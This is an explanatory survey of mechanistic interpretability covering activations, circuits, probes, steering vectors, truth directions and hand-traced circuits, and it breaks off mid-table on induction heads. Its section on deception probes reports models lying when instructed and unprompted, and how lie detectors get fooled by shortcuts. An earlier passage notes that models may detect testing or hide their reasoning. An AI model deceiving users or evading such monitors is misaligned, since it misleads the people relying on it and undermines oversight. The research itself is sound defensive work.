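# Interpreting activations and finding circuits: the two classical problems of mechanistic interpretability and the progress on them

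## The two problems and the parts of a model they concern

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal parts. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Engineers choose the form of the calculation and the training procedure, and training sets the weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a gap, because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Anyone with the finished model can read every weight, but the values alone do not show what any of them is for.

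When a neural network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, before producing its output. The first problem is to interpret these activations, which means finding out what they represent. The second is to find circuits, which means finding out which computation produced a given activation and what later computation uses it. Suppose a language model completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". Interpreting its activations would mean finding out whether some of the numbers computed midway through the model represent France. Finding the circuit would mean working out which parts of the model computed those numbers from the word "Eiffel", and whether the parts that make "Paris" a more likely output depend on them.

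### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and predicts the next one. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer in a stack, 96 in GPT-3, then reads from the stream and adds a vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and only holds the running sum. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

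Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (a multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward layer). Attention heads move information from one token position to another. For position i, a head gives each position j up to and including i a weight A(i,j), and these weights add up to one. It then adds to the stream at position i the vector

Σj A(i,j) · M r(j)

where r(j) is the residual stream at position j and M is a matrix that training has fixed. The formula splits the head's work in two. The weights A settle which tokens the information comes from, and M settles what the head copies from them and in what form it arrives. A single head works in a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so many heads can operate side by side without disturbing one another.

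The MLP works on one position at a time. Its hidden units are the neurons. In the simplest version a neuron computes

a = ReLU(u·r + b)

and adds a·w to the stream. Here u, b and w are weights, and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The vector u determines when the neuron fires, and w determines what it contributes when it does. Some newer models, Llama 3 among them, multiply the result by a second weighted sum of the stream. A neuron's activation can then be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts w.

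After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with one vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called the token's logit, and a standard function converts the logits into probabilities. A transformer with no layers could predict the next token only from the current one, for example "Obama" after "Barack", so everything else a transformer does comes from the heads and neurons in its layers.

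Because each part only adds to the stream, the final stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. The logit of "Paris" is therefore a sum with one term for each part of the model, and researchers can calculate how much a given head or neuron contributed. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, but for a fixed input this is roughly multiplication by a constant, so the logit is still a sum.) These terms cover only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may add nothing directly to the "Paris" logit but still affect it by supplying input that a neuron in layer 20 depends on.

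The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so an individual neuron is at least a natural candidate for a unit with its own meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. A single coordinate of the stream is therefore not a natural candidate, and researchers look for meaningful directions instead. A single MLP layer, which reads from and writes to the stream, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. This is part of the reason to expect superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions.

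### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents and uses. For example, "this text is in French" and "a quotation mark is still open" could be features. A property that can be decoded from the activations but plays no part in the computation is not a feature. A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation.

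The terms "feature" and "circuit" got their present sense from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay about an image-recognition network, InceptionV1. The essay defined a feature as a direction, or weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, and a circuit as a set of features with the weights that link them. Researchers have since used both terms more loosely. Barez and colleagues allow a feature to be any geometric structure in the space of activations, because some concepts seem to lie along curves or surfaces. The nodes of a circuit may now be whole attention heads or MLP layers. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a capability and test it over a whole dataset, while others trace the computation behind a single answer. Two papers that each report "the circuit" for a task may therefore describe quite different objects.

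### Two networks with the same behavior

A very small case shows why watching a model's behavior cannot settle either question. The task is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Logicians know this function as XOR. Network A computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2·h2

and network B computes

g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = g1 + g2.

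| x1 | x2 | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: y | B: g1 | B: g2 | B: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output on every row, but their hidden units compute different things. In network A, h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 fires only when both are. The output is the count, minus 2 when h2 fires. In network B, g1 fires when only the first input is on, g2 fires when only the second is, and the output adds them. Unlike h2, neither hidden unit in B distinguishes "both on" from "both off".

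A and B give the same output when the inputs are 0 or 1, but when both inputs are one half, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

People concerned with AI safety face the same difficulty with much larger models. A model may pass every test using a computation that fails on other inputs, or because it detects that it is being tested. Reading a model's written reasoning helps somewhat, but may be becoming less effective. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites this as a reason to inspect activations directly.

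Looking inside distinguishes network A from network B, but it does not always leave only one explanation, even for a single network whose weights are all known. For example, h1 counts the inputs that are on, but it can also be read as "at least one input is on". If all that matters is whether the output exceeds one half, then "at least one, and not both" explains network A as well as counting does.

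Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the extent of this ambiguity. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, which was small enough to test every sub-network. They found 85 circuits, or sub-networks that reproduced the behavior perfectly on their own. They then listed every way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested every match by swapping activations between inputs and checking that the output changed as the algorithm required. Both algorithms passed, with 159 different matches in total.

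The median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

These are toy networks, and a task with two binary inputs puts very few constraints on an explanation. Richer tasks may help, since the count fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, though it leveled off after four gates. But the ambiguity also appears in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differ in structure but are interchangeable in function. Someone who wants to predict or adjust a model's behavior can work with several explanations if they agree on the relevant cases. But those explanations may disagree on inputs that nobody has tried, which is a problem for anyone who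 wants to know what the model will do there.

### Why neither problem can wait for the other

Tracing a circuit requires units that someone can describe. Polysemantic neurons make this difficult because they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider individually.

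Interpreting activations also depends on finding circuits. The same essay gives seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Four of them concern what makes the neurons fire: images optimized to excite them, photographs that excite them strongly, artificial curves, and photographs rotated gradually until one neuron stops firing and the next starts. These four could all hold for a neuron that the rest of the network doesn't use. The other three arguments come from the circuit. The weights leading into the neurons show a method for detecting curves. Later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. And when the researchers set all the weights by hand, following the method they had found, the result behaved much like the original.

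A neuron's effect on the output can also differ from what its firing suggests. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model toward the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Similarly, in Network A, "both inputs are on" is a fair description of when h2 fires, but only its output weight of −2 shows that it cancels the count.

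### Three grades of evidence

Claims about features and circuits rest on evidence of different strengths.

The weakest is correlation, where an activation goes up and down with a concept. If we add a third unit, h3 = ReLU(x1), to network A with an output weight of zero, its activation matches the first input perfectly but has no effect on the network's output.

Researchers can get stronger evidence by intervening, which means changing the activation and seeing whether the behavior changes. Setting h3 to zero, an ablation, has no effect. Setting h2 to zero raises the output for "both on" from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three rows of the table unchanged, so the network depends on h2 in exactly the case that the description names. But finding an effect is not enough to explain the behavior. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several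 interpretability methods, including causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Running the same method on a random network is therefore a useful control.

The strongest evidence for an explanation is that it correctly predicts what will happen in cases that weren't used to form it. For example, "both inputs are on" and "the amount by which the total exceeds one" describe h2 equally well in the table, but they lead to different predictions when x1 is 2 and x2 is 0. The first description implies that h2 is 0 and the network outputs 2, while the second implies that h2 is 1 and the output is 0. The network outputs 0, so the first description is wrong outside the four cases it came from, even though it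 passed both the correlation test and the ablation.

Different predictions test different claims about a model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons partly by using them to predict how the neurons would fire. Accurate predictions of this kind support a claim about what the activation represents. A claim about the circuit needs other predictions, such as what the model will output after an untried intervention.

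## Concepts as directions: probes and steering, 2016 to 2026

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, such as the part of speech of a word, from a model's activations. Work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, as Barez and colleagues recount, and produced a long catalogue of properties that one can read in this way. The standard version is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it the form

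p = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the activation at one layer, W and b are the probe's weights, and softmax turns the resulting scores, one per class, into probabilities that add up to 1. For a yes-or-no property this reduces to p = σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector w defines a direction in activation space, and the probe's output depends only on how far h lies along it.

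To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labeled examples, records the activation at the chosen layer, and adjusts W and b until the probe assigns high probabilities to the correct labels. The model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples not used in training.

Alain and Bengio placed probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and trained each to predict a picture's category. The error rate fell from 94% near the start of the network to 31% at the end. It fell because the later layers hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can use. They can't contain more information about the picture than the earlier layers, which are their only source. Some of this improvement doesn't require training. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across layers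 with random weights. Probes therefore need the random-network control as well.

### Control tasks

A probe has its own weights, so it may learn the task instead of revealing what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. They also trained probes on a control task, for which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have memorized each word's tag.

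A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real task.

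Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because each word's identity is easier to read from the first.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorization. Researchers can answer part of this objection by designing the control around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by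 reading only the position. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing).

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present and easy to read. The model may never use it.

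### The linear representation hypothesis

A single vector can be used to read a concept only if the model represents that concept along a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is that models do this. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) pointed out that people used the name for three claims: that pairs of words differing in the same concept differ by the same vector, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. They also worked out how the three claims are connected.

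Write λ for the final residual stream and γ(y) for the vector that the model compares with it to score token y. The probability of y is then proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Take the concept "male or female". On the first claim, the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on are all positive multiples of one vector g. It follows that

log( P(queen) / P(king) ) = λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king) = α (λ·g)

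where α is a positive number that depends on the pair of words. If the next word is going to be "king" or "queen", a linear probe with weights g gives the odds, and the same direction works for every other pair.

Adding a vector v to λ changes these log-odds by α(v·g). A good steering vector for gender therefore has v·g > 0, and v·g′ = 0 for the vector g′ of any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in English or French. Park and colleagues proved that v has both properties if it is the shared difference between pairs of contexts like "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,".

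The vectors for reading and steering a concept are therefore different. The angles between concepts are also less meaningful than they may seem, because multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ changes the angles but leaves the model's probabilities the same. Park and colleagues proposed measuring angles with the inner product gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ g′, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors. They aimed to make independent concepts perpendicular, and under an inner product that does so, the reading and steering vectors coincide.

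In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that this theory covers only the last layer, while many probing and steering results come from the middle of a model. They also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, and hardly any observation could refute the weak one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

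### Finding a direction and steering with it

A concept direction doesn't require a trained classifier. One can average the activations for examples with the concept, average those for examples without it, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Steering then replaces an activation h with h + αθ while the model runs. A positive α pushes the activation toward the concept, and a negative α pushes it away.

Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions. The model represents truth by adding (2, 0) for a true statement and (−2, 0) for a false one. It also adds (1, 1) if the statement mentions a city and (−1, −1) if it doesn't.

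| Statement | Activation | After adding (4, 0) | After adding (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, city | (3, 1) | | |
| True, no city | (1, −1) | | |
| False, city | (−1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| False, no city | (−3, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −3) |

The activations of the true statements average (2, 0) and those of the false statements average (−2, 0), so θ = (4, 0). Adding θ to a false statement's activation gives the activation of a true statement with the same subject.

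A trained probe would learn a different direction, (1, −1), because the gap between true and false statements is widest along it. A statement's score along this direction is its first coordinate minus its second, which is 2 for both true statements and −2 for both false ones, whether or not they mention a city. The direction is therefore excellent for classifying, but to raise a false statement's score from −2 to 2 along it, we have to add (2, −2), which equals θ minus twice the city vector. This turns the false statement about a city into a true statement about something else, and moves the other false statement to a point that no statement in the example produces.

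Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this argument against logistic regression, the usual way of training a linear probe. They recommended using the difference of means as the concept direction, and correcting for the spread of the data when the only aim is to classify similar examples.

The difference of means depends on balanced data. If all the true statements in the example mentioned a city and none of the false ones did, θ would be (6, 2), a mixture of the direction for truth and the direction for mentioning a city.

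Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, applying this method to character traits. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure. Given a plain-language description of a trait, an automatic process collects activations from when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between the means of the two sets. Without retraining the model, developers can subtract a multiple of the vector to suppress the trait, or use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present. This is useful because fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) sometimes changes a model's character unintentionally. Later work extracted vectors for both ends of each "Big Five" personality trait and combined them to control several traits at once.

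Whether a chat model refuses a request also depends largely on a single direction, as Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024.

### Othello

Checking whether a model uses a direction is easier when researchers can describe the model's task completely. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model received only the sequence of moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares, and was not given the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorized games can't account for this, because when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on games with that opening was still only 0.02%.

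They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error of about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer cut the error to 1.7%, but it stayed near 26% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had been less accurate because of the labels used to train them. When they labeled discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of black or white, accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. The two sets of labels contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is. But black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered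 moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones, so color is an XOR of ownership and turn, which no linear function of those two inputs can compute. A probe with a hidden layer can compute XOR, so it can compensate for a poor choice of labels.

The probe's vectors also worked for steering. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" vector to the residual stream at every layer. In 1,000 test positions, they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the number of wrong or missing moves per position from 2.72 to 0.10. This was slightly fewer than with Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, which repeatedly adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

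This is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board to choose moves. Late in the game, however, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did, so the model may also have a shortcut for nearly full boards. Editing the board representation still changed the model's moves in those positions, with 0.11 errors on average.

### Directions for truth

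A direction for truth would be more useful than one for Othello discs, since it might reveal when a model outputs something that its activations represent as false. Researchers can look for one by training a probe on statements that people have labeled true or false, but this doesn't help with questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a method that needs no labels.

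Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and does the same for "No", so that the difference in wording does not dominate. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

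The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by always outputting 0.5, but then the second term would be 0.25. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two terms add up to only 0.01.

On ten datasets, and averaged over five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The search can't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever choice scored better. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were little affected, but UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on it did not fall.

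Changing "Yes" to "No" reverses other properties besides truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the most prominent difference left between the two versions after removing the difference in wording need not be the model's knowledge.

Marks and Tegmark returned to labeled data and chose statements that would separate truth from probability. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and likely to be written, but among negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the true ones tend to be unlikely text. Probes trained to identify likely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements in some of these datasets. In Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("larger than" and "smaller than") correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.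 A direction that works across such different topics more plausibly represents truth than one that works on a single template.

They then gave the model a statement about a Spanish word, asked whether it was TRUE or FALSE, and shifted the activations along each probe's direction. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect. A score of 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labeled true ones, or the reverse. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

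| Training data | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

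The three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well but differed greatly in how much they changed the model's answers, though this difference was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. High accuracy shows that true and false statements lie on different sides of a boundary, but only an intervention can show which direction the later layers respond to.

The last row shows a limit of interventions too. They can show that a direction affects the output without showing that "truth" is the right name for it. The direction in that row came from text that was neither true nor false, but it still changed many of the answers, possibly because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish statements.

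### Circles and curves

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit well as positions on a line. A line from Monday to Sunday puts those two days farthest apart, even though they are consecutive. A circle keeps all consecutive days next to each other, and "three days later" becomes a rotation by three sevenths of a turn.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Their interventions indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate, for example, which day comes a given number of days after another. They also reported that position on the circle for days varies continuously with time, with late hours shifting a day's activation toward the next day.

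More recent work supports the circular arrangement but not the continuity. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B and found that they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they pushed the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to the next day along the circle. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When they steered around the circle at an early layer, the model's behavior stayed nearly constant close to each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states.

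Weekdays are a discrete concept, so this result may not extend to colors or other continuous quantities. A model can also represent a concept as a circle without using the circle in its computation. Gupta and colleagues cite Feucht and others (2026), who found that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts using base-10 addition instead.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a task that involves tracking many more values than the seven days of the week. To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, a model must determine when the next word won't fit, though its input is only tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this by adding up the lengths of the tokens in the current line. The running count of characters lies along a curve in a low-dimensional part of activation space, and attention heads then twist the curve. Gurnee and colleagues compare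 the features along the curve to place cells, neurons in animal brains that each respond to one location. They tested their account with interventions and also found character sequences that disrupt the count, which they liken to visual illusions.

Such findings refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but a researcher can still read a position on a circle with two linear probes, one for each coordinate. Steering needs more care, because moving an activation in a straight line from Monday to Thursday takes it across the middle of the circle instead of around it.

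### Probes for deception

The probes most closely studied for safety try to detect deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested these probes in scenarios where a model deceives without being told to, for example about insider trading. Whether the probes transfer matters because developers can easily produce instructed lies for training, but a monitor has to catch uninstructed ones.

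One probe probably cannot cover every case. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Choosing the best single probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The second gain is an upper limit because it relies on choosing probes after seeing the results. On synthetic data, though, probes matched to a known type of deception often beat the baseline.

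Part of the trouble is that other things also change when a model lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the normal assistant consistently said. A model playing a flat-earther may not count as lying, but a user would get the same false information either way.

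In the easier test, each answer came with the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the character's prompt. In the harder test, both the true and false answers came after the character's prompt. A third test used simple questions where only the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B.

| How the probe was built | Own prompt | Same prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
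|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Follow-up question: "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Paired true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score well below 0.5 means that the probe systematically ranks false answers as more truthful than true ones. In the last column, the older probes were evidently tracking whether the answer followed instructions. Honesty and obedience usually occurred together in the data used to build these probes, and the same kind of correlation caused the mixture of truth and cities in the numerical case.

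Von Klinski and colleagues broke that link by training the new probe on simple facts and on questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but its result on the characters is better evidence because its training included none of them. The probe also scored above 0.9 on both Gemma models in both tests with characters.

The tests do not cover every shortcut. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. Something other than the three shortcuts von Klinski and colleagues identified was misleading it.

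*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* reports that, in its steering experiments, being able to detect deception did not mean being able to control it. It cites a similar result by Galeone and colleagues (2026), who found that the direction for whether a model recognizes a subject was perpendicular to the direction for declining to answer questions about it.

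## The first circuits, traced by hand, 2020 to 2023

Probes and steering vectors begin with a concept that a researcher has chosen in advance. The researchers who traced the first circuits began instead with a network's own neurons and weights, and tried to work out what each one did. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues drew on thousands of hours of this work, much of it on the image-recognition network InceptionV1, and made three claims:

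- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and people can understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues modeled their list of claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of these, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues called their own claims speculative and thought they were worth stating strongly even if one turned out to be false.

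### Curves, cars and cats

Their most detailed case was a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The neurons' main inputs are simpler curve and line detectors.

The weights connecting a simpler curve detector to a full one form a 5 × 5 grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights trace a curve, and the weights around it are negative or close to zero. The later neuron therefore fires when the earlier one has found short pieces of curve all along the arc. When the two neurons prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. The next neuron in the family has the same pattern of weights, rotated.

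This account leaves out many smaller weights that Olah and colleagues did not understand. Their tests also could not rule out rare cases in which the neurons fire for something other than a curve. A later article, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), is devoted to this circuit.

A circuit for cars was more surprising. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than giving it a neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it frees neurons for more important uses. A later layer can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs don't appear in the same picture. Many features can share neurons this way because a space with n dimensions has only n perpendicular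 directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

Superposition could explain the neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Images optimized to excite this neuron contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it didn't seem to be responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. Researchers proposed a different reading of the neuron in 2026. Polysemantic neurons like this one make circuits hard to trace, so Olah and colleagues hoped for a way to "unfold" a network into one with a separate unit for each feature, or to train networks without such neurons.

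"Zoom In" describes the evidence for its third claim, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, as anecdotal. Two simple features from early layers appeared in four well-known image networks. One was curve detectors, and the other was neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects. If the claim were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models one at a time, and start again whenever those models changed.

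### The two parts of an attention head

InceptionV1 has no attention heads, so language models needed a new method. Elhage and colleagues began with the simplest cases, transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. As described earlier, a head adds Σj A(i,j) · M r(j) to the residual stream at position i. The weights A come from a score for each pair of positions:

s(i,j) = q(i)·k(j), A(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σm exp(s(i,m))

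The query vector q(i) is a linear function of the stream at position i, which receives information. The key vector k(j) is a linear function of the stream at position j, which could supply it. The sum over m covers every position up to i. A head therefore attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query.

Elhage and colleagues use the term "query-key (QK) circuit" for the matrices that determine a head's attention scores, and "output-value (OV) circuit" for the matrices that determine what the head copies.

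In a one-layer model without MLPs, one can multiply these matrices out into two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the score between any two tokens. The OV table gives how attending to a token changes the logit of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, which is too many to read, but the largest ones are informative. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be mainly copying, meaning that attending to a token made the same token more likely to come next.

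The tables also explain some odd mistakes. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At "in" and at "at", it attends back to "keep", and its OV circuit raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no access to the word the head is attending from, so the head must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

### Induction heads

In a two-layer model, attention heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues found that this mainly produced induction heads, which complete the pattern A B … A with B. For example, given "red fox ran red", an induction head would predict "fox".

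| Position | Token | Added to the stream in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | (no earlier token) |
| 2 | fox | "the token before this is *red*" |
| 3 | ran | "the token before this is *fox*" |
| 4 | red | "the token before this is *ran*" |

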